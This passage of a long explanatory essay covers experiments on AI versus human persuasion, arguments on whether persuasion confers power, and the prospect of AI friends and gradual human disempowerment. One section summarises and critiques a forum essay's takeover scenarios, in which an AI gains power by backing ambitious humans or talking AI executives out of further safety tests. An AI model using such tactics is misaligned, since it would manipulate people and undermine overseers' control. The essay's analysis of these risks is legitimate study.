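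No individual human did better than the AI average either. The researchers estimated a separate effect for each persuader in the first two experiments, and the highest was 9.9 points, against 13.9 for the AI. Most persuaders had held only about 10 to 20 conversations, so the method pulls each person's estimate towards their group's average. Without this adjustment, three of the 318 persuaders scored significantly above the AI, but about 16 would have done so by chance if every human had been exactly as persuasive as the AI. Someone more persuasive than the AI could still exist, but these people differed so little in ability that such a person would have to be very unusual.

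The AI led on all ten issues and in nearly every group of participants the researchers examined. Its lead was larger among people who were initially less favourable to the proposal, and slightly larger among those who knew less about the issue.

### Why the AI won

In chess and Go, people have improved by studying the programs that beat them. The researchers gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool to see if the same would happen in persuasion. Debaters could talk to the AI, read its instructions, see how much each of their own conversations had changed someone's mind, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. They came back writing 19% more words per message and making 54% more factual claims. Their persuasiveness rose by only a point, which could have been chance. The AI's lead fell from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The 6.0 is larger than the lead over debaters in the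 table because it uses only the AI conversations from the same experiment.)

Slowing the AI down and shortening its replies worked much better. The debaters' replies had averaged 54 words and taken about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. When the researchers made the AI wait about as long as a debater and limited it to messages of similar length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points either way.

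The models kept missing the target length for their messages, so the researchers corrected the target each day. The new target was (E − pM) / (1 − p), where E is the debaters' average message length, M is the AI's average so far and p is the share of conversations already completed. For example, if E was 51 words and the AI had averaged 60 halfway through, its target for the second half would be 42 words.

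Under these limits, the AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of about 37. Participants rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less from it. Their ratings of how well it understood them fell only about half as much, and they found it more humanlike. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, AI and human persuaders did not differ significantly in persuasiveness.

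This is good evidence that volume matters, though it doesn't fully isolate the effect of the number of claims. The limits changed the AI's speed, length and content at once, and nobody randomly assigned the number of claims. Hackenburg and colleagues also can't say why more claims would work. Each one might persuade people a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that a particular person cares about, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case. They found that the AI used fewer words of total certainty than the human persuaders, so the confident style that seemed to help Claude in the quiz cannot explain the AI's lead here.

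Whether this result makes the AI "superhuman" depends on which conditions have to be equal. The AI qualifies if both sides need only the same chat window and message limit, but it was only as good as a well-prepared debater once typing speed was taken into account. The first comparison matters more for most practical purposes, because campaigns won't slow their chatbots down to human typing speed. But the second suggests that the AI had no special insight into people and was doing what a good debater does, several times faster.

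Participants were very poor at telling whether the claims were true. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relationship with whether people felt that their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with feeling well informed as accurate ones were. Some of the models were more accurate on average than the humans and others far less, so the problem isn't peculiar to AI. In the quiz, people did catch some of Claude's falsehoods, but the questions had definite answers that many of them already knew, unlike many of the figures in an argument about housing policy.

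### Raising money for charity

In the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023, to raise money for the same charity. They compared the canvassers with Claude Opus 4.6, the most persuasive model in the earlier experiments. After the conversation, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus.

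Earlier work had found that packing a conversation with information was less effective at getting people to act than at changing their opinions. So for this test, the researchers instead told Claude to explain concretely what a donation would achieve.

Compared with the control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more on average, and people who talked to Claude gave 21.3p more. Claude's effect was about three times as large, but that ratio is rough because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. The 14.7p gap between the two is more certain, with a range from 11.3p to 18.1p. The first version of the paper reported a gap of 10.8p, which is the figure in issue 462 of *Import AI*, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. People who talked to Claude were also more likely to donate, and those who donated gave more.

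Participants also rated Claude above the canvassers on all seven persuasive techniques the researchers asked about, including stirring their emotions and helping them plan to give. It seems unlikely that Claude was better at all seven. As the researchers acknowledge, people who have just given money may rate whoever asked them more highly on everything.

Clark called the paper's results "definitive" and concluded that those who control AI could change society, which is a separate question from who is more persuasive in a conversation. "Definitive" is close to fair for typed conversations between strangers. The donation result deserves more caution, because signing up to a monthly payment is a different kind of decision from the one participants made, which was to give away part of a bonus they had only just received, at a loss of no more than a pound.

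### What lasted, and what the experiments could not test

The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 re-rated their opinions. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's remaining effect was 1.9 points, about 1.5 more than the humans'. Participants in the charity experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation, and neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

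A lasting effect of two points after 15 minutes of typing is not negligible, and its persistence makes it less likely that participants had simply told the researchers what they wanted to hear. Still, most of the initial effect had worn off. Repeating the conversation might renew or increase the effect, but Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test that. The quiz results suggest that repetition could also work against an AI persuader if people notice that it has misled them.

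All the conversations were in writing, which probably matters. A debater who takes 95 seconds to write 54 words produces about 34 words a minute, while ordinary speech runs at around 150. Speaking would make the humans several times faster and the AI much slower, since a 294-word reply takes about two minutes to say aloud. If volume explains the AI's advantage, a spoken contest should be much closer. The researchers say that voice, video and face-to-face conversation still need to be tested. They also mention recent studies in which video added little to the persuasiveness of a political message, so meeting in person may help humans less than expected.

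The software also held the humans back by preventing them from pasting in prepared paragraphs or starting to type before the other person had replied. These rules stopped people from secretly using AI, but a real campaigner would have a file of arguments ready. The researchers also accept that salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than debaters and canvassers.

Some of the analysis is difficult for outsiders to check. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that funded the work, does not allow the release of most of the transcripts, because they contain personal details and because someone could use them with the results to train a persuasive model. Other researchers can reanalyse the ratings and the counts of claims but can read only 24 of the conversations.

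The people the AI tried to persuade had also agreed to take part in a paid study. Outside a study, people who don't want to hear an argument about housing policy can close the window. The levers study gives some reason to think they might stay. Its participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid in full, but they stayed for seven on average.

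## Does winning arguments give power over people?

AI systems can now out-argue skilled humans in typed conversations with strangers. How much power this gives anyone depends on how many people will listen and how long they stay persuaded. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier has given detailed reasons to expect it to have very little effect, even if AI becomes far more capable.

### Why people are hard to fool

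Mercier set out his theory in the book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) and later applied it to AI in an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and runs a podcast. He starts from an argument that the biologist Richard Dawkins and a colleague developed in the 1970s and 1980s. Animals keep sending signals only if doing so benefits them on average, and other animals keep responding only if they benefit too. Some gazelles, for example, jump on the spot in front of wild dogs. A sick or old gazelle can't do this, so the dogs can tell from the jump which animals would outrun them, and both sides avoid a chase.

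Mercier thinks early humans were suspicious and slowly became more open to what others told them. Chimpanzees usually take no notice when a person points to help them find something. Humans rely on what others tell them for almost everything, and he argues that they could become so open only because they were good at checking what they were told. He calls this combination of openness and checking "open vigilance".

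People first judge whether a claim is plausible by comparing it with what they already believe, so you would probably doubt someone who said there was an elephant in your garden. An implausible claim can still win people over if it comes with a good argument, or if the speaker seems well informed and honest. People judge honesty partly by incentives, which is why poker players don't trust an opponent who advises them to fold. In experiments on questions such as the length of the Nile, people who learn of someone else's estimate move only about a third of the way towards it. They move further when the other person can explain how they know.

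One objection is that these checks evolved in small groups and may fail against modern persuaders, just as our evolved taste for sugar leads us to overeat modern food. Mercier answers that even most overweight people eat only about 10% more than they should, which he thinks is not bad given the temptations. But the comparison may favor his critics, because people gain weight through small excesses repeated over years, and small daily influences on opinion might build up in the same way.

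Mercier doesn't claim that the checks always work. Freethink's *Hugo Mercier says we've been misinformed about misinformation* reports that he once gave 20 euros to a well-dressed stranger who said he was a doctor and didn't have his wallet. The stranger left a phone number that nobody answered.

Mercier explains many false beliefs by distinguishing beliefs that people act on from beliefs that they merely hold. An employee who saw their boss shredding evidence would be frightened and would probably keep quiet. People who believe that the CIA organised the attacks of 11 September 2001 say so publicly and show no fear of the CIA. Mercier thinks people are less careful about beliefs they don't act on because being wrong about them does them little harm.

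People often risk little personally by being wrong about government policy, so changing their policy opinions in an experiment may be weak evidence that an AI could talk someone out of their savings. But individual voters also risk almost nothing personally by how they vote, and Mercier accepts that careless beliefs can do great harm when many people share them.

### Why Mercier expects little from AI

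Mercier agreed with his interviewer that AI persuasion would probably level off not far above that of the most charismatic humans. His main reason was that people have little attention to spare. The internet already holds more articles on any subject than anyone will read, so another thousand would make no difference. An AI might write a more persuasive book than any human could, but he expects it would have few readers, most of whom would already hold strong views.

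He saw more promise in personalised arguments. He thought the philosopher Peter Singer would persuade more people if Singer could answer each reader's objections in person. But few people would have time for that conversation, and an argument made for one person is harder to pass on to others. This matters because much persuasion happens when people repeat to friends what they have heard.

Mercier said in the interview that he didn't know much about language models, and later experiments have given his views mixed support. He expected good arguments in long conversations to change minds, and chatbots do seem to persuade people by supplying more arguments. But he also found it hard to imagine how anyone could hold such conversations on a large scale, and a chatbot can hold millions of them at once.

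Another result fits less well with the idea that people mostly accept what they already think. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of participants who initially opposed a proposal supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of humans. These participants were also poor at noticing false claims, perhaps because people need some knowledge of a subject to judge whether a claim is plausible.

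### What it costs to get a hearing

The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that researchers have focused on how much a message changes each person who sees it and neglected how many people see it, though even a persuasive chatbot has no effect if nobody uses it.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared the persuasive effects of chatbots and other political messages. In the first experiment, some participants discussed university fees for undocumented immigrants with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while others watched a three-minute video in which a teacher described his students. Both treatments raised support for lower fees by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points five weeks later. In a second experiment, a newer Claude model was no more persuasive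 than real campaign advertisements lasting 30 to 60 seconds.

The researchers had based the chatbots' instructions on training materials for canvassers, which told them to listen, show understanding and build rapport. Focusing on facts was the most successful strategy in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, so a chatbot that did this might have beaten the advertisements.

Chen and colleagues then estimated the cost of persuading one voter. Political advisers told them that showing a YouTube advertisement cost about 5 cents per view. They assumed that its lasting effect outside a survey would be only 1% of the 5 points they had measured, or 0.05 points. At that rate, persuading one person would take 2,000 views and cost $100.

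They bought advertisements on Meta's social media platforms inviting people to talk to the chatbot. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations, at about $3.68 each including the cost of running the model. If one conversation in 20 persuades someone, the cost is $74 per voter persuaded. Offering people a dollar to take part reduced the estimate to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific, a website for paid surveys, reduced it to $48.

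These assumptions heavily favour the chatbot. Chen and colleagues had asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video's effect would survive outside a survey, and the median answer was 14%. They used the lowest answer, 1%, for the videos but assumed that the chatbot would keep its whole effect. With the median answer, the videos would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, much less than the chatbot. The researchers acknowledge the imbalance. They also treat a change of opinion on one policy as a vote, although many people vote for their party despite disagreeing with some of its policies.

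The bigger obstacle was getting enough people to talk to the chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the offer of a dollar, 73 (less than 1%) sent it at least two messages. Chen and colleagues estimate that a campaign showing the same offer to 130 million Americans would get 1.1 million such conversations and about 57,000 votes. A model twice as persuasive might double the votes, but it would not make anyone more likely to click on the advertisement.

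### Reach, fading and rivals

The effect on a population is the share of people reached, multiplied by the immediate effect on each of them and by the fraction of that effect that lasts. Suppose 5% of a population has a conversation with an AI that moves their attitudes by 10 points on a 100-point scale, and half the effect lasts. The population's average attitude moves by 0.05 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.25 points. Making the AI twice as persuasive would raise this to only 0.5 points, while reaching everyone would raise it to 5 points.

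The share of the effect that lasts may be less than half. In Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, about 15% remained, which would move the average in the illustration by less than 0.1 points. The researchers had thought that AI persuasion might fade faster than human persuasion, because long and rapid messages give people less time to think of objections. But at least as large a share of AI's effect lasted as of the human persuaders' effect.

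The fading of persuasive effects matters more to anyone who wants to change a society's beliefs permanently than to a campaign that needs people to stay persuaded only until they vote. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) found signs that the effect of a short article or video clip can last up to a week, so a campaign can wait to advertise until just before the election.

Opponents can also use AI. Mercier expects better writing tools to make every side's material more engaging, leaving the balance roughly unchanged. This is plausible for a presidential election, in which two rich parties compete for the same voters, but less so when a company lobbies over an obscure regulation without organised opposition. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap AI persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with richer opponents, but could also favour whoever can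 afford the best systems.

Even when rivals cancel each other out, humans may lose influence. If both parties replace their canvassers with more persuasive chatbots, the election result might stay the same, but people would do less of the persuading. The chatbots' suppliers could also gain power, since they can decide which positions their models will argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that suppliers could have this power even if every campaign had equal access to the models.

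### If most people talk to one system every day

The calculation looks very different for an AI system that most people already use every day, because nobody has to pay them to start a conversation. Suppose, again as an illustration, that 60% of a population uses the same assistant, that it moves each user's opinion on some subject by 0.1 points a day, and that 40% of any effect remains after a month, about what researchers found for GPT-4o.

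If the effect fades at a steady rate, a fraction r of it survives each day. Here r is about 0.97, because 0.97³⁰ is about 0.4. The total effect grows until each day's fading cancels that day's new persuasion, levelling off at 0.1 / (1 − r), or about 3.3 points per user. Averaged over the whole population, that is about 2 points, eight times the result of the one-off campaign, even though each day's effect would be too small for any ordinary experiment to detect.

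Nobody knows whether persuasion builds up like this. Baum and colleagues concluded that an experiment to measure the combined effect of repeated exposure to partisan media would need an unrealistic number of participants. Repetition can also backfire. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes an experiment in which researchers repeatedly showed 845 people messages about climate change. People who trusted scientific authority became more supportive of action, while those who distrusted it found the messages more tiring and became less supportive. An assistant that kept returning to one subject might likewise divide its users or drive some of them away.

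But an assistant could influence people without repeatedly returning to the subject, through which facts it mentions when they ask. Under Mercier's theory, people would also have reasons to trust it, because they learn who is competent by seeing who turns out to be right. If a friend fixes their computer, for example, they go back to that friend with the next problem. An assistant that gives correct everyday advice could earn the same trust, like the assistant bot that Barnes imagined. The checks that protect people from a stranger's chatbot might therefore make them more receptive to their own assistant.

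*Artificial Influence* (2023), which predates most of the experiments, suggests that AI systems with personal ties to their users could change opinion across a society quickly, because they would persuade millions of people directly without waiting for those people to persuade others. If so, it matters less that personalised arguments are hard to pass on.

The podcast host Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Mercier, also doubts that AI will cause a collapse in public understanding. In *AGI disagreements and misconceptions* (Wiblin and Rodriguez, 2025), he observes that American newspapers and broadcasters once repeated the government's misleading account of the Vietnam War, and that the internet has since split people into groups with different beliefs. He sees an advantage in this split because people are now less likely to all make the same mistake. If most people used a single assistant, that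 advantage would shrink. Several competing assistants would preserve more of it, unless their developers all trained them to lean the same way.

### Could a personal assistant filter out persuasion?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, expects AI assistants to protect people from persuasion by other AIs. *Why They Disagree* reconstructs his argument from a podcast interview: an AI that tries to persuade someone will have to go through that person's own assistant, which will be at least as intelligent and will block manipulation much as a spam filter blocks junk email. He adds that new technologies have always led to countermeasures, and that advances in AI spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead.

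An AI assistant could work well against unwanted messages from strangers. It could check dozens of an AI persuader's factual claims in seconds, while few people would check them all themselves. It could also write a reply arguing the other side. If AI persuades mainly by producing claims faster than people can examine them, an equally fast checker is a sensible defence.

Persuasion is harder to filter than spam, though. Almost nobody wants junk email, but most people want to hear good arguments for changing their minds. A one-sided case can also consist entirely of true statements. The assistant would have to decide what counts as manipulation, which would give it a great deal of influence over its user, who would see only what it let through.

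LeCun's forecast therefore depends on who controls the assistant. A company could train it to favour the company's products or politics, and a government could require it to block certain views. Users could find this hard to notice because they would not see what the assistant had removed. If users had full control, some would choose an assistant that agreed with them, and it might filter out accurate criticism along with the propaganda. The best protection would probably be to let people switch easily between assistants and let outsiders test how each one treats opposing views.

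The assistant might also be open to persuasion itself. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) tested AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks, on coding and web research. Compared with a neutral conversation of the same length, a persuasive one was associated with changes in how the agents worked afterwards. The agents that gave up their stated position more readily did not reliably change their behaviour more. A developer therefore couldn't show that an assistant was safe from outside influence just by checking whether it stuck to its opinions.

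### Would a modest advantage be enough?

Small effects can still decide important outcomes. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of almost six million. At the prices Chen and colleagues estimated for their chatbot, winning that many votes would cost $26,000 to $40,000. Even if the true price were a hundred times higher, a presidential campaign could afford it. But nobody knew beforehand that so few votes in one state would decide the election, and Al Gore's campaign could have bought the same service.

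*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay on the internet forum LessWrong, makes the case that an AI seeking power would not need extraordinary persuasive ability. It describes a debate with a friend who compared power to an efficient market. In the friend's view, people notice when someone uses a new trick to gain power, and they adapt and resist. In response, the essay argues that Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon took over countries using human abilities, so an AI with similar abilities could do it by working through human allies. The AI could support many ambitious people at once and put more effort into those who made progress.

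This might work even if each person is unlikely to succeed. If an AI supported 1,000 people who each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of taking power, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 63%. But their chances wouldn't be independent, because if people discovered one such scheme, they would look for others, which is the friend's point about resistance. The historical examples also come from the few who succeeded, and the essay accepts that most people with such ambitions fail.

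Its other proposal is to persuade a few people in important positions, starting with the heads of AI companies. These executives already tend to expect AI to turn out well, and people are generally biased in favour of things they helped to create. An AI that won over one of them could gain access to hundreds of millions of users and to software that runs almost everywhere. This approach avoids the problem of attention, since these people have good reason to listen to their own systems.

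The experiments provide little evidence about whether the AI would succeed, because moving strangers' opinions by an average of 13 points on a policy they hardly think about is very different from persuading a particular executive to give up control of a company. The executive also has colleagues, a board and competitors who may object. In a more believable version, the AI would only have to convince someone who already hoped it was safe that further tests were unnecessary.

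The essay also cites people who have developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots as evidence that AI can take control of human minds. It concedes that these people are probably more mentally ill than average. Their cases show that chatbots can seriously harm some people, but not that an AI could choose particular people and steer them towards its own plan.

One commenter argued that evolution has rewarded persuasion for far longer than it has rewarded mathematics, so humans should be closer to their limits in persuasion and AI should take longer to surpass them. The commenter doubted this argument because language models were already fairly persuasive, and the later contests give more reason to doubt it. Another commenter pointed out that the cult leader Charles Manson controlled his followers with drugs and power games as well as words. This objection has held up better because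 typed debates about policy don't test those methods.

A third commenter imagined a likeable AI that was not especially clever but brought talented people together to work for it. The commenter doubted it would attract the right people, because the plan would need young engineers and security experts, and the users they had seen become attached to chatbots were mostly older women. This is one person's impression, and a different chatbot might appeal to different people.

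Someone else asked what an AI could do with its power if it still needed humans to keep civilisation running. One person suggested in reply that it would convince people that AI was now safe and encourage them to build robots to take over the work. Until those robots existed, the AI would need a great many people to keep cooperating, and any of them might change their minds.

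## The case that people will prefer AI friends and partners

People who want an AI as a friend come back to it of their own accord, whereas a chatbot that argues about housing policy has to find people willing to listen. Several writers expect friendships with AI to become common, and some think they could eventually outnumber friendships between humans.

### Conversation with someone who knows you

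*Can AI partners make human ones pale in comparison* argues that shared background makes talking to a loved one special. A partner can remind you of what you care about when you face a hard career decision, and a couple can have a joke that takes one syllable to tell. The essay predicts that software will know far more about its user than any human could, and will have a perfect memory and endless patience. Such a partner would already know why you were depressed, and would ask only because explaining would make you feel better.

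A model has no life experience, though, which people usually need to understand one another. The essay concedes that Tolstoy needed about 50 years before he could write as he did about unhappy families, but argues that a model could combine his novels with news, online conversations and other records, and might reach equally deep insights after days of training. When the essay appeared, language models could not write well at the length of a novel, which requires a consistency that a long-term partner also needs. The essay predicted that this limitation would be temporary.

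It also notes that every couple has some dreadful conversations, and that the right mixture of good and bad can hook people for life, as casinos and social media have found. A company could adjust an AI partner to produce that mixture. If so, the partner that people find hardest to leave might not be the one that treats them best, and figures on how many users stay would not show how well it treats them.

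The essay answers doubts that such a relationship would be real by comparing the AI to a boyfriend in Australia. If you know him only at a distance, it shouldn't matter whether he lives in a house in Brisbane or in a data centre there. But most long-distance couples hope to meet, and a human boyfriend is free to leave. The essay treats that freedom as a flaw, since the AI will stay for as long as you pay the subscription. Even so, the essay predicts no demographic crisis, and in one of its scenarios AI partners end up like pornography, a guilty pleasure that doesn't replace the real thing.

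### Barnett's argument

Matthew Barnett went further in *We probably won't just play status games with each other after AGI*, arguing that AIs would take part in social life too, as friends, partners and rivals. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.) He was answering a common prediction that once AI has made food, housing and other goods plentiful, only status would still be scarce, and people would spend their time competing with each other for it.

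Developers can train an AI to be patient, funny, empathetic and clever, and Barnett thinks they can do it without human lapses. He accepted that the AIs of January 2025 fell short, partly because their long-term memory was too poor for a meaningful relationship over many years. But he expected that AIs would eventually surpass people in everything that makes someone a good friend, and he thought robot bodies could make them feel normal to be around. He predicted that sceptics would resist at first, but in time deep ties with AIs would seem as ordinary as smartphones.

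The point about training is convincing for traits that show quickly. A rater can tell within minutes whether an answer is patient or funny. Loyalty and courage show over years, usually when they require sacrifice, and developers have little data on such behavior.

The smartphone comparison is weaker. Smartphones became nearly universal partly because it is hard to bank, travel or keep a job without one, whereas someone with no AI friend can still do all of these things. Pets may be a closer comparison, because having one is socially accepted and many people love theirs, but plenty of people choose not to have one.

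Barnett used a thought experiment to answer the objection that an AI friend would never feel real. In it, you find out that your closest friend has been a robot all along. You would be deeply confused and have a lot of questions, but he suspects that most people would still care about the friend, because the shared memories and emotional connection would remain. If he is right, a friend doesn't have to be biological for the friendship to matter.

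The story suggests that an attachment can survive the discovery that a friend is a robot, but it gives less reason to think that one would form. In the story, you believe the robot is human when you meet it and are friends for years before you find out, whereas someone choosing an AI companion knows from the first day. Kleinert and colleagues' experiment on closeness suggests that this early knowledge matters somewhat. The story also assumes an AI good enough to be your closest friend, which is part of what Barnett needs to prove.

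Suppose you had confided in an AI for years and then learned that a call centre employee had typed every reply. Many people would be horrified, even though their friend had turned out to be human. Some of the shock, both here and in the story of the friend who turns out to be a robot, comes from the deception. Our reaction to that story is therefore a poor guide to how we would feel about a friend we knew was a robot from the start.

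Some of Barnett's readers thought AI friends might change how people treat each other. People who feel insecure in relationships often behave in ways that drive others away, so they miss the good experiences that could make them more secure. One commenter suggested that an infinitely patient AI could provide those experiences. If that worked, AI friends could lead some people back to human ones. Another commenter doubted that reassurance makes people secure, and predicted that many would always find a way to feel insecure.

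Others asked whether advanced AIs would want to date humans. Developers could build them to want it, but if the AIs were conscious, that might be a form of slavery.

### Why "many" is easier than "nearly all"

People differ in how much they care whether their company is human. In a simple illustrative model, let A be the AI's advantage in social appeal over the humans someone could spend time with instead, and let h be the extra value that person places on company being human. The person chooses the AI when A is greater than h.

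Suppose premiums follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The share of people who choose the AI is then Φ(A − 1), where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

| AI's advantage (A) | Share choosing the AI | Share if 20% refuse at any quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 13% |
| 1 | 50% | 40% |
| 2 | 84% | 67% |
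| 2.64 | 95% | 76% |
| 3.33 | 99% | 79% |

Even when the AI has no advantage, 16% of people choose it because their premium is negative, meaning they would rather deal with a machine. Raising the advantage from 1 to 2 wins over another 34% of the population. Going from 2 to 3 adds only about 14%, and going from 3 to 4 adds about 2%, because the remaining people care most about human company. A company can therefore win a majority by making its AI somewhat more appealing than people, but it needs a much larger advantage to win over the customers who like the idea least.

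If a fifth of people refuse AI companions no matter how good they are, perhaps for religious reasons, the share of people who choose them can never exceed 80%. A fifth of the world's population is about 1.6 billion people, who could still be friends and partners with one another.

Barnett would reply that the premiums will shrink. In the model, lowering the average premium from 1 to 0 has the same effect as improving the AI by one unit, so an AI with an advantage of 1 would win over 84% of people instead of 50%. But the result also depends on how much the premium varies from person to person. If the standard deviation were 2 and the mean still 1, the AI would need an advantage of about 4.3 to win over 95%.

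One person's choice could also affect another's. If your friends spend their evenings with AI companions, they have less time for you, and your own AI looks better by comparison. Suppose the AI's advantage grows by 1 as the share of people choosing it goes from none to all. An AI that starts with an advantage of 1 would then end up with about 78% of people, instead of the 50% it would get without this effect. But the AI's advantage could instead shrink as more people chose it, if they came to value human attention more as it became rarer.

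Near-total dominance also requires people to prefer AI on nearly every occasion, and someone who prefers an AI's company at three in the morning may still want a sister's at a funeral. Suppose a man has five close friends and relatives, and for each of them there is an 84% chance that he likes the AI better. If the five comparisons were independent, he would prefer the AI to all five only 42% of the time. The real figure would be higher, because a man who likes machines will tend to favour the AI in every comparison. Still, if even one person is irreplaceable to him, he will not choose the AI on every occasion.

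Psyche's *Why we're falling out of love with our AI confidants* describes an experiment in which 556 people rated replies from an older version of ChatGPT, from expert crisis responders and from people with no expertise. The raters found the chatbot's replies more compassionate and preferred them, though by a smaller margin when they were told which replies came from the chatbot. This suggests that, for this task, people on average place some premium on a human reply, but less than the AI's advantage at writing kind messages. Choosing a friend is a bigger decision than rating a message, and the AI's appeal may not last, since the article also reports that the people who embrace AI confidants most strongly often become disillusioned.

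Many people already use chatbots for personal, emotional or social purposes. Harvard Gazette's *When lonely hearts turn to AI* (2026) cites a study in which more than a quarter of American adults had done so, including nearly 40% of those under 50. These figures don't measure preference, since someone can ask a chatbot about a break-up and still like their friends better. To find out how hard it would be to win over the last few per cent of people, researchers could offer the same participants AI companions of varying quality and see at what point, if any, each person switched.

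### Losing influence without a plot

Barnett expects people to enjoy a world full of AI friends, but David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, worries about who would steer it. In a 2025 essay that also ran in The Guardian Weekly, he wrote that AI developers were on track to build better replacements for people in almost every role, including as friends and romantic companions. This could happen without any AI plotting against humanity. *Are humans becoming obsolete?*, a summary from Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, where he holds a chair, mentions some of his evidence, including that people rate AI doctors more highly than human doctors for bedside manner and that AI assistants offer company at any hour.

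In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud expanded on the paper's argument about culture, which he credits mainly to his co-author Jan Kulveit. His extreme example of harmful customs dying out was the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that rejected violence and sex and no longer exists. Wealth has already weakened this check on culture, since a rich society can survive bad ideas for a long time. The spread of a single global culture has also weakened it, because fewer rival groups are left to take over.

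Duvenaud expects AI to weaken the check further. AI systems could develop ideas and norms by talking to one another, and these would not need to suit humans. People would also absorb more of their culture from machines because they talked to them so much. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, said he already spent close to half his office time interacting with AIs, so their ideas were passing through him and affecting what he did.

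People used to fight over the wording of Wikipedia articles, and Duvenaud sees them starting to fight similarly over chatbots, because ChatGPT's framing of a controversial subject could become the default answer. AI companions could extend this influence to private life. Someone who talks to an AI partner every night might get their ideas about how much to forgive a parent, or whether to have children, from those conversations.

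*Superintelligence and the Decline of Human Interdependence*, originally a ten-minute speech, predicts that the largest effects of advanced AI will come from tools that serve human interests "too well" and gradually reduce people's dependence on one another. It rejects the picture of advanced AI as an alien species that threatens human survival.

The speech is openly speculative, but it suggests why good AI friends could cause trouble even if they never pushed an opinion. People put up with each other's moods and settle their quarrels partly because they need each other, and someone with a perfect companion has less reason to do either.

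Duvenaud makes a similar point about governments, telling 80,000 Hours that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." He thinks Western states have treated people well for the past two or three centuries because freedom and private property were the best way to achieve growth, which depended on people.

### From lost company to lost control

However, Duvenaud was talking about labour, and much of his argument is about labour too. If machines did all the work, governments would have less reason to keep their citizens educated, free or content, even if everyone still had human friends. AI could therefore take away people's influence without becoming better company than humans. People could also keep their political influence after losing human company. A widower whose only companion is an AI can still vote as he likes, though the AI or its developer could persuade him to vote differently.

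Competition is also weaker in friendship than in business. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people who resist replacing humans with machines will eventually lose out to those who don't. A firm that keeps its human workers may go bankrupt when its rivals automate, but keeping human friends doesn't carry that risk. The economic argument can therefore hold even if everyone would rather employ humans, while the social argument holds only if people like AI friends more than human ones, or at least find that their friends do.

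Lost friendships could still make it harder for people to organise, since people often join a union or a protest because a friend asked them to. Duvenaud gives the example of a coup in which someone announces on the radio that he is the new president. People can ring soldiers they know to ask whether it is true. An army of robots would remove that check. AI companions would weaken it without removing it, because people whose friends were mostly machines would know fewer soldiers.

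Affection could also give AIs power. Wiblin suggested that some AIs would campaign for legal rights, and that society could hardly refuse forever if they were more productive, intelligent and charismatic than humans. Duvenaud agreed that refusing would be very unstable. People in love with an AI would presumably be among the first to support its claim to rights. AIs with rights could own property, and if they invested better than people, their share of the world's wealth would grow.

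The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* reports on an Anthropic study of about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Anthropic looked for conversations that could distort someone's beliefs, values or actions. It found severe potential to distort beliefs about reality in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, value judgements in 1 in 2,100 and actions in 1 in 6,000. Milder forms appeared in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70.

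Emotional attachment to the AI, which appeared in about 1 in 1,200 conversations, made these problems more likely. Some users treated Claude as an authority, called it "Master" or "Guru", and asked its permission for basic decisions.

These rates are low, and they measure the potential for harm rather than actual harm. They might be higher for AI companions, because attachment is more common among people who use an AI for friendship, and because the highest rates in the study came from conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm also became more frequent between late 2024 and late 2025, though Anthropic could not establish why. But when a woman sends her boyfriend an angry message that Claude drafted, she loses very little control over her life, and humanity's control is unaffected. The study shows how attachment might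 weaken a person's judgement, but we can't tell from it whether humans would become unable to steer their societies if this happened to enough people.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual disempowerment scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Duvenaud's essay allowed for delays but argued that we should assume continued progress across the board. For AI companions, this assumption matters most near the top of the scale. In the invented model, an AI that stopped improving at an advantage of 2 would win over 84% of people but not the rest.

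Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why humans would fail to keep even a small share of the wealth forever, and that any particular scenario sounds far-fetched. He also thinks life could be good for a long time before AIs and humans had to compete for land or energy.

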